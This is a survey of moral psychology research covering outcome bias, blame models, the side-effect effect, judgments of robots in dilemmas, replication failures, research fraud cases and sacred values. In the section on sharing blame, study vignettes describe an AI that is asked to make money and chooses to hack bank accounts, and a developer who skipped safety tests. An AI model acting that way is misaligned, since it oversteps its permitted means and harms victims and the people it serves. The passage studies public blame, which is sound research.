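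Cushman tested this with a story about a runner, Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing they will kill him. In one version, the rival is unharmed. In the other, he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Participants chose a prison sentence for Brown. Of those who read the harmless version, 19.5% gave him no prison time, compared with 34.5% of those who read the fatal version. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%.

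Brown does the same thing in both versions, but more people let him off if his rival dies. On Cushman's account, people respond to a death by looking for its cause. Some find it in the hazelnuts and stop there, without considering what Brown tried to do. If nobody dies, there is no cause to find, so people judge him by his intentions. The experiment used only one pair of stories, and the published text of the fatal version mixes up the runners' names at one point, which may have confused some participants if they saw the same text.

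Another explanation is that people treat the result as evidence about the agent's mind. Kupfer et al. (2026) call this "backwards inference" in *Mental states*. Someone who hears that Peter killed a girl may suspect that he was driving more recklessly than Hal. This inference could be reasonable when people know little about what happened. It explains judgments of the two drivers better than judgments of the poisoning story, because the hazelnuts reveal nothing about Brown.

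Cushman also suggests that the search for a cause develops first in childhood, and that judging people by their intentions develops later without replacing it. The evidence is mixed. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite studies in which adults still respond to outcomes when nobody intended harm, as the proposal predicts, but also studies in which preschoolers already pay some attention to intent.

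### Whether people find the facts before they blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue in *A Theory of Blame* that people follow a set order when they ask the questions that Daniel's neighbor asked about her hungry cat. In their path model, people notice that something has broken a norm, then decide who caused it, and then whether it was intentional. They then consider the agent's reasons or, if it was unintentional, whether the agent should and could have prevented it. If no agent caused the event, people don't need to ask about intention (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012). In Peter's case, people conclude that he killed the girl unintentionally, but that he should not have driven drunk and could have taken a taxi. Hal failed in the same duty, but people blame him for damaging a tree. In this model, the two drivers get different amounts of blame because people blame them for different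 events.

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people often blame first and interpret the evidence afterwards. In his culpable control model (Alicke, 2000), they react at once to a bad act, person or result, and then read the evidence in a way that supports their reaction. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, call this "blame validation". In Alicke's best-known case, a man speeds home and has an accident. People see him as more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. His reason for speeding should not affect whether his driving caused the crash, and in the path model people settle causation before they consider reasons.

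A recent test gives the path model partial support. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. The jurors first said whether each party had caused the harm and whether that party should and could have prevented it, and then divided the fault. When these answers implied that one party deserved more blame than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when the jurors' answers were identical for two parties, the parties received similar shares in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance.

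The model is therefore better at predicting which party gets more blame than how much each gets. But the study cannot show whether Malle or Alicke is right about the order, because a juror who already wanted to blame someone could have answered the factual questions in a way that supported blaming them.

### The chairman and the environment

In 2003, the American philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a company's vice president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment, and 82% said that the chairman harmed it intentionally. In another version, the program helps the environment and the chairman is equally indifferent, but only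 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

This difference is known as the side-effect effect, and it has replicated very well. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, tested nearly 8,000 people on the case and found an effect of d = 1.75.

The result is hard to explain if people decide whether an act was intentional before they evaluate it morally. *Blaming Mindreaders* contrasts two views of why people call acts intentional. On the theory-of-mind view, they do so mainly to explain and predict behavior. On the evaluative view, they do so mainly to assess the act morally, and may already hold the chairman responsible before they call the harm intentional.

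A defender of the theory-of-mind view can reply that the two chairmen's choices reveal different things about them. The one who harms the environment had a good reason to stop and went ahead anyway. The one who helps it had no such reason, so his choice reveals less about what he is willing to do. People could use this difference to understand the chairman who does harm without first blaming him.

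The wording of the stories also affects these judgments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments with similar stories about humans and robots. With the original descriptions, participants saw bad effects of a human's action as more intentional than good ones. When the researchers removed references to the agent's mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, participants saw good effects as more intentional, for both humans and robots. This suggests that the chairman's declared indifference explains much of the asymmetry, and that a bad result alone is not enough to produce it.

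### What would have happened otherwise

To decide whether someone caused a harm, lawyers often ask whether it would have happened without that person's action. People's everyday judgments about causes also depend on imagined alternatives, but some alternatives are easier to think of than others.

*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) reports evidence that moral judgments can affect causal ones. In one experiment, a receptionist keeps pens that assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. People agree that the professor caused the problem but not that the assistant did, even though the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone.

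Alicke could say that people want to blame the professor. But they may also find it easier to imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant not taking a pen when that was allowed. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* supports the second explanation with three experiments in which nobody did anything immoral. Participants saw people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than ignorant people who acted the same way. They also thought of more ways the knowledgeable people could have prevented it.

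A reply to Malle and colleagues, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, therefore proposes that blame and judgments of cause influence each other. Blaming someone may lead people to imagine what he could have done differently, which makes him seem more of a cause and increases the blame. If so, the steps of the path model are a good list of what people consider, but people don't follow them in a fixed order.

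### Robots in moral dilemmas

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues were the first to compare moral judgments about humans and robots, in two experiments with 316 people. In the scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will crash unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner.

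According to a summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people considered the sacrifice wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the man much more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action, though the robot's appearance also made a difference.

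*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military dilemma in which people did not hold humans to a stricter rule against killing than machines. A drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. People blamed a human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, and again blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Perhaps they think a pilot's role includes a duty to complete the mission and do not see a machine as bound by that duty.

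Other researchers have found no difference between humans and robots. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) also used the mine dilemma, in an experiment with 1,002 Americans. They found that 71.1% said the repairman could permissibly divert the train, and the same percentage said so about the robot. When the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. A fourth group judged the engineers, and 62.9% said they could permissibly program the robot to divert the train.

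Every robot has a designer, so the extra sentence mainly drew attention to a fact participants could have worked out. Chen and Xie conclude that seeing the human role makes people more deontological. But the differences were modest and only just significant (p = 0.029 between the robot described with its programmers and the robot described without them), and mentioning the company may instead have made people suspicious of its motives. The study also asked about permissibility, not blame, so it doesn't contradict the earlier findings on blame.

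### Whether machines should decide at all

People can think a robot should divert the train and still object to leaving the decision to a robot. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on who should make decisions about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. On a five-point scale, participants rated human drivers 4.3 and computer programs 2.8 for making life-and-death decisions (d = 1.60). The aversion was smaller but still large when a doctor or a computer chose risky surgery for a child who then died (2.8 and 1.9, d = 0.79). It remained even when the decision turned out well.

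Bigman and Gray trace the aversion partly to how people see machines' minds. Participants rated the machines lower than humans on agency and much lower on experience, the capacity to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for part or all of the aversion. But making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not make people more willing to let it decide, which is evidence against a simple causal role for experience. Limiting the machine to giving advice did reduce the aversion, and so did giving it greater expertise, if the researchers made that expertise very obvious.

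*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that people object to some machine decisions and not to others. In studies it describes, people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's. Yet they accepted either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. A general aversion to machines would have affected their judgment of the machine in both cases.

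### Sharing blame between people and machines

Awad et al. (2020) asked people about cars in which one driver steers and another, human or machine, can intervene. When only one driver made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies, but only 2.6 in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

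In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve carmakers, so regulation may be necessary. A gap of 2.6 points gives little support to this warning, but *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* raises a similar worry. Its participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognized that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. We would not expect this from the path model unless participants thought that the driver's duty to stay alert mattered more than the ability to react.

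Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such bias against humans. In their studies, people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) got a more complicated result with stories in which someone hacks bank accounts. They varied who gave the instruction and who chose to break the law. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

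| What happens | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the AI more than its user if the AI chose the crime, which fits Meier and colleagues' finding. But they blamed a person more than an AI for the same act. They gave 87 points of blame to a person who obeyed an order to hack and 47 to an AI that did so, perhaps because people think that a human can refuse an order more easily. If the AI had chosen the means, it made little difference whether it also chose the goal, such as gaining power.

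In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft, although the developer was far removed from it. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. People may therefore divide responsibility among the humans involved and judge the AI separately.

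Seeing a mind in an AI system may also shift blame away from people. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, December 2024) found that people who saw an AI as more humanlike blamed it more and the humans involved less. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much jurors blamed an AI system and how much agency (0.12) or experience (0.11) they saw in AI. But the jurors were asked about agency and experience in the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

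Under American law, an AI system cannot be at fault because it is not a legal person, so jurors who would blame it have to assign that blame elsewhere. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them this was not allowed and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three participants each originally gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the third participant's change would cost the victim $15,000.

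In 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with noticeably more fault than before. This figure depends on the debatable assumption that the company should take over all of the AI's share. In 27% of cases, the victim or the user received noticeably more than a proportional share. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because people often change their ratings when they judge a case twice. The study had no group that divided the fault again without hearing about the law.

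## Disgust, moral priming and honesty research after the replication crisis

In Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick feeling usually comes before a moral judgment. If so, a feeling from another source might also change the judgment. Suppose Daniel's neighbor smells rotting garbage on the stairs just before she finds the empty bowl. She may then judge him more harshly, although the smell has nothing to do with him.

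Psychologists call an emotion incidental when it is unrelated to the matter being judged. A similar idea is priming, in which a word, image or task brings something to mind and so influences what a person does next, usually without her noticing. Experiments on both produced some of the best-known results in moral psychology. From about 2011, psychologists found that many published results, in this area and others, did not recur when other laboratories repeated the studies, a problem that became known as the replication crisis. In a few cases, the original data turned out to be fabricated.

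### Disgust from an unrelated source

In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) used hypnosis to make easily hypnotized people feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants later judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained their word. They also judged a student more harshly when the word appeared in a story where he did nothing wrong and arranged discussions for the student council, but their average rating was still only about 14 out of 100.

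In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Schnall, Haidt and colleagues produced disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a memory of something disgusting, or a film clip of a man searching a dirty toilet. The spray made people's moral judgments harsher in general. The other three did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

In a 2011 experiment, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, sweet punch or water, and asked them to judge acts such as eating one's dead dog. The bitter drink led to much harsher judgments than water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

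Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three claims about disgust. The first, which few dispute, is that people feel disgust because they have judged an act wrong. The second, which most of the experiments tested, is that disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more severely. The third and boldest is that disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong.

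### What happened when researchers pooled and repeated the studies

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher. Disgust had a small average effect (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Correcting the published studies for publication bias lowered their average to −0.01. The effect was no larger for impure acts than for other wrongs, although it would be if disgust had a special link to purity.

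Even 0.11 may overstate the effect of disgust. Someone who watches a drug addict dig through a toilet may disapprove of him as well as feel disgusted, and someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be angry with the experimenter. Either reaction could make later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect.

A study would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The groups in the bitter-drink experiment had 15 to 21 people.

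Schnall and colleagues replied in 2015 that tastes and smells might be especially powerful. Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects for them, partly because of the bitter-drink experiment. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, therefore combined 11 replications of that experiment with 1,137 participants. People found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7. But their average wrongness ratings, out of 100, were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. The overall differences were not reliably different from zero. One further analysis found judgments about 3 points harsher after the bitter drink than after water, but none found them harsher than after punch.

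Schnall and colleagues had also argued that people discount their disgust if they notice where it comes from. Participants who had not guessed any of the hypothesis did judge more harshly after the bitter drink than after water (72.4 and 67.9). But judgments after punch were about as harsh (72.2), so disgust cannot explain the difference.

These results don't refute Haidt's model. Disgust at an act itself may affect how people judge it even if disgust at an unrelated drink does not, and other emotions, such as anger, may matter more. But experiments on incidental disgust were arguably the best evidence that feelings cause moral judgments, and that evidence is now very weak.

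### People who are easily disgusted

People who are more easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23. Differences in disgust sensitivity therefore account for about 5% of the variation in moral judgments.

The correlation does not show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter disgusting things, such as dog mess on the sidewalk, because someone has broken a rule. Strict people may notice such things more and so feel disgusted more often. Landy and Piazza (2019), in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts extreme judgments, including nonmoral ones, so some people may simply react strongly to everything.

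### Washing and moral cleansing

If physical disgust and moral condemnation are linked, washing might make people feel morally cleaner or judge others more gently. In 2006, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported that people who copied out a story about sabotaging a coworker found cleaning products more desirable than people who copied out a story about helping one. They called this the Macbeth effect, after Lady Macbeth's attempts to wash imaginary blood from her hands. Brian Earp and colleagues repeated the experiment in Britain, the United States and India, and in 2014 reported finding no effect in any of the three countries.

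Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film clip made milder moral judgments. The effect was large (d = −0.85), but the experiment had only 44 participants. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated it with 126 people in 2014 and found no difference (d = 0.01). Schnall objected that many ratings in the replication were at the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. Johnson and colleagues reanalyzed their data without the extreme ratings and still found no difference.

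Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz argued in 2021 that the full range of studies supports real effects of cleansing. Critics replied that the preregistered replications had mostly failed. These replications are better evidence than a large collection of small studies, which publication bias can distort.

### Honesty reminders and signatures

Other researchers hoped that small reminders could narrow the gap between what people think is right and what they do. Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In their best-known experiment, students searched a series of grids for pairs of numbers that add up to 10, and could earn money for each grid they said they had solved. Students who could not cheat solved about 3.1 grids. Those who could cheat reported 4.2 if they had first listed ten books they had read, but 2.8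 if they had first tried to list the Ten Commandments.

In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a registered report in which many laboratories repeated the experiment. In the main analysis of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, participants who recalled the commandments reported solving 0.11 more grids than those who recalled books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In the original experiment, the commandments group had reported solving about 1.45 fewer.

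A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. Two of its three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, customers of a car insurance company reported how far they had driven. Those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

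The five authors and two colleagues published six new studies in 2020, including a direct replication, with 1,235 people, of one of the laboratory experiments. Signing at the top made no difference. They also noticed in the insurance data that the two groups' earlier odometer readings differed by about 15,000 miles on average, which would be extremely unlikely if the company had randomly assigned thousands of customers to the two forms.

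More explicit promises may increase honesty more than changing where people sign a form. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths with 21,506 people who played a game in which they could earn more by evading taxes. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An oath states exactly what people are promising, whereas with a list of commandments they have to work out for themselves how it applies to number puzzles.

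### Moral licensing

Reminding people of their own goodness might also make them behave worse. According to the theory of moral licensing, people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. In a 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman.

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less morally after doing a good deed. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies put the average effect at d = 0.31. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected this figure for publication bias in 2019 and got −0.05 with one method and 0.18 with another. Amanda Rotella and colleagues later combined 111 experiments and found a small average effect (g = 0.18). The effect was much larger when someone had observed the good deed (0.61) than when nobody had (0.14). People may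 therefore be relying more on the good impression they have made on others than on a private sense of moral credit. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so a direct test would have to vary only whether someone observes the good deed.

### Fraud by Stapel and Hauser

Small samples and selective publication are enough to produce impressive results that later fail to replicate. Most failed replications involve no fraud, but a few researchers did make up data, and others face fraud allegations, which they deny.

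Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, published many priming studies, including one reporting that litter and disorder make people more likely to discriminate. Three young researchers in his department thought his results looked too good to be true and reported him in 2011. Stapel admitted that he had invented data, sometimes for experiments that never took place. University committees found fraud in 55 of his papers, and journals have retracted 58.

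Marc Hauser, a Harvard psychologist, coauthored the 2006 and 2007 studies of trolley cases and the doctrine of double effect. Members of his laboratory reported him after they watched videos of monkey experiments and could not find the behavior he had recorded. In 2010, Harvard held him responsible for eight instances of misconduct, and he resigned the following year. In 2012, the US Office of Research Integrity also found misconduct, including fabricated data in a published monkey study. Hauser acknowledged mistakes but neither admitted nor denied misconduct. The findings did not concern his research on human moral judgment, and other teams have found similar patterns in trolley cases.

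### The insurance data and the case of Dan Ariely

In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper. Three psychologists who study research methods, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, run the blog, and they had worked with an anonymous team. The analysis relied on knowing what real mileage looks like:

- Most people drive moderate distances and few drive very far. In the data, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further.
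- People often round their mileage, and the customers' first readings contained many round numbers. The second readings did not. Numbers ending in 000 were no more common than other endings, as one would expect from a random number generator.
- Half of the first readings were in one font and half in another. Nearly every reading in the first font had a close match in the second, between 0 and 1,000 miles higher, as if someone had copied the data and added random numbers.

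The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. Its authors all accepted that the insurance data were unreliable, but nobody has officially established who fabricated them. Ariely was the only author who had dealt with the insurer. He denies falsifying anything and said he had received the data from the insurer. The insurer said in 2023 that it had supplied a much smaller dataset and that someone had then altered and enlarged it. In 2024, Ariely said that an investigation by his employer, Duke University, had concluded that the data were false but found no evidence that he had knowingly used false data.

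In September 2026, a journal retracted another influential paper by Ariely, a 2002 study with Klaus Wertenbroch that reported that people perform better with evenly spaced deadlines than with a single final one. The journal retracted it after a failed replication because it could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, according to Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026).

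In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) analyzed files that someone using Ariely's e-mail address sent to another researcher in 2006. In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 participants had the same three scores as another participant. Only 11.7% of the task times that participants reported were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication. Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data, and reached a similar conclusion about the paper's other main study in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026).

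Ariely has argued that the files may not contain the actual data, but the files reproduce all the averages in the paper's main figure. He also says his records and memory are not enough to explain the anomalies. He and Wertenbroch asked for the retraction. As far as Simonsohn and colleagues know, Wertenbroch never had access to the data.

### The findings against Francesca Gino

The 2012 paper on signatures also contained a laboratory experiment for which Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, had handled the data. Data Colada told Harvard of its concerns about this paper and three others in 2021, and published its evidence in 2023. The experiment's spreadsheet was sorted by group and participant number, except for eight rows that were out of place. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order it calculates formulas in, and that record suggested that someone had moved rows from one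 group to another. These rows contributed a great deal to the result.

Two of the other papers were about feelings of moral impurity. One reported that people who had argued against their own views wanted cleaning products more. In its data, 20 students answered "Harvard" when asked what year of college they were in, and almost all gave extreme answers that supported the hypothesis. The other paper reported that professional networking can make people feel morally dirty. Some of its participants gave networking the worst possible ratings but described it in cheerful words.

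Harvard's investigation made it possible to check this last suspicion directly. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How a Dataset Was Altered*, compared the published data with the file that the investigators treated as the original, which came from Gino's account on the survey platform. He reports that the two files differed in the way Data Colada had inferred.

Harvard's investigators concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct. Journals retracted all four papers, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations and has sued Harvard. In 2023, she said she had found the correct dataset for one study and that Harvard had used the wrong one. According to Simonsohn's *Metadata Falsificada* (2026), Harvard alleges she fabricated that file.

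In early November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that the judge found substantial evidence to support Harvard's decision to punish her but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim that Harvard broke its contract with her. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report her argument that three of the four papers were too old for Harvard to investigate under its own rules. She also says the finding on the fourth relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disputed. At the end of November, the court had not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's defamation claim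 over the disputed file was still pending.

Data Colada has also made a new allegation, about a 2011 leadership study that has not been part of Harvard's findings. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2026), in *Data Falsificada #5*, compared the published data with an earlier file from a research assistant. The number of T-shirts folded differed for 29 of the 159 participants. Honest corrections should be about as likely to weaken the predicted result as to strengthen it, so the direction of the changes can help distinguish correction from tampering. Simmons and colleagues consider the changes evidence of fraud.

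### What held, what shrank and what fell

| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Easily disgusted people judge more harshly | Correlation of 0.23 in 72,443 people | Held, but the cause is unclear |
| Most people cheat less than they could | In 90 experiments, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying | Held |
| Doing good makes people feel free to do wrong | From 0.31 to between −0.05 and 0.18 after correction | Shrank |
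| Unrelated disgust makes judgments harsher | 0.11 on average, and about zero after correction | Shrank, perhaps to nothing |
| A bitter taste makes judgments harsher | No effect compared with a sweet drink | Fell |
| Washing one's hands makes judgments milder | No effect in a larger replication | Fell |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating | No reduction in 19 laboratories | Fell |
| Signing at the top makes people more honest | No effect in six new studies | Fell |

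Fabricated data cannot show that a hypothesis is false. Researchers rejected the claim about signatures because careful new studies found no effect, and they would have rejected it even if the insurance data had been genuine. But the data in the retracted papers on moral impurity are no longer evidence for or against the idea that networking makes people feel dirty, so researchers would need new experiments to test it.

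## Sacred values, moral conviction and belief in moral objectivity

In most experiments on honesty, people trade a little integrity for a little money. Many say that other things they value are not for sale at any price. A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. It is easy to confuse such a refusal with moral conviction, the sense that one's attitude on an issue is a matter of right and wrong, or with moral objectivism, the belief that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks. The three often go together, but each can occur alone:

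- **Refusing to trade:** A widow would not sell her wedding ring for any sum. She sees nothing immoral in selling a ring and doesn't mind if other widows sell theirs.
- **Moral conviction:** A man avoids meat because he feels that killing animals is wrong. He would still eat a hamburger for $1,000, and he thinks that right and wrong depend on each person's outlook.
- **Moral objectivism:** A student is sure that one side is right about research on human embryos, whatever anyone believes. She has no idea which side it is, so she has no attitude to feel strongly about and no value to protect.

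### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value more narrowly, as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent worth. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary goods, as when someone pays to have a house cleaned. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a child's life and money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, such as the lives of two children.

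Tetlock and colleagues argue that taboo trade-offs offend people because some relationships rule out certain comparisons. On this view, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars is a poor friend, whatever the figure. Difficulty alone does not explain the offense, since shoppers routinely compare unlike goods without offending anyone. If the comparison itself offends, people should object to the thinking as well as to the decision, and object more the longer the person deliberates.

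To test this, the researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he can pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old called Johnny, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, only one liver is available for transplant, and he must choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Robert decides either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. The table shows average outrage at him on a scale from 1 to 7.

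| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of spending on the hospital | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spends on the hospital instead of saving Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Saves the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Taking a long time to decide made Robert look worse when he was weighing money against Johnny's life, even if he ended up saving Johnny, but it made him look better when he had to choose between two children. People seem to infer from his hesitation what he takes seriously. The study cannot show whether the time he took or the difficulty he had in deciding mattered more, because the two always went together.

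People who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (4.9 versus 4.1 out of 7). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that even reading about a taboo trade-off makes people feel morally contaminated, but they accept that the story may instead have convinced people that sick children need more help. This simpler explanation is worth taking seriously because other findings on moral cleansing have replicated badly.

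Communities also disagree about what is taboo. In another experiment, politically active students judged the buying and selling of things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly objected. Socialists disliked even routine purchases more than the other groups did. Only 12 of the students were libertarians, but their responses differed greatly from those of the other groups.

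### Protected values and how firmly people hold them

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call values "protected" if people say they would not give them up for any benefit. They propose that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than judgments about outcomes, which makes them similar to deontological verdicts in dilemmas. On this account, someone with such a rule about forests would think it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one. She would also refuse to buy shares in a logging company, even if her purchase made no difference to any tree. Because absolute rules can conflict, she may also deny that trade-offs are ever necessary. Baron and Spranca found that each of these tendencies was associated with refusing trade-offs, and Lim and Baron reported similar patterns in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

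Later studies complicate this account. Tanner and Medin (2004), in another paper called *Protected Values*, found that people with protected values about the environment felt obliged to act more often than they felt forbidden to act. Those with strong protected values gave the same answers whether a scenario described outcomes as gains or losses, while others showed the usual framing effects. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) measured preferences in two ways. People with protected values seemed indifferent to quantity under only one of the two methods, so their apparent indifference may come partly from how researchers ask.

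Nobody can consistently give a value infinite worth. As Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out, people who did would have to devote all their time and money to it. They also could not take any risk with it, because the expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which is infinite for any probability above zero. Someone who thought the loss of a species infinitely bad would have to reject even a 1 in 10 million chance of it.

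Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people accept this consequence. They asked 49 people whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant. Some said that any amount of a given harm ruled out the wheat. Even so, they approved the wheat in 43% of such cases when its benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5% of cases.

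They may have treated very small risks as zero, but that is hard to defend when a government applies a policy repeatedly. If each of 20 decisions carries a 10% risk of losing a species, the chance of losing at least one is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Asking people to look for exceptions also weakened their refusals. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, some participants tried to think of a benefit that would justify acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species. The share of these acts that they called unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" fell from 48% to 34%. For acts they had not been asked to reconsider, the share stayed about the same (46% and 47%).

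Baron and Leshner overstate slightly when they conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Most refusals remained after people were asked for exceptions, and most of the exceptions they found traded like for like, such as some lives for more lives. A person can accept that tragic trade-off and still refuse to trade a life for money.

Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert could say, for example, that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children. He would then be weighing lives against lives, though the facts might be the same.

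### Money and symbolic concessions in a real conflict

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people whose homes and land were at stake, unlike students and paid volunteers, who have little to lose by changing an answer about wheat. The participants were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

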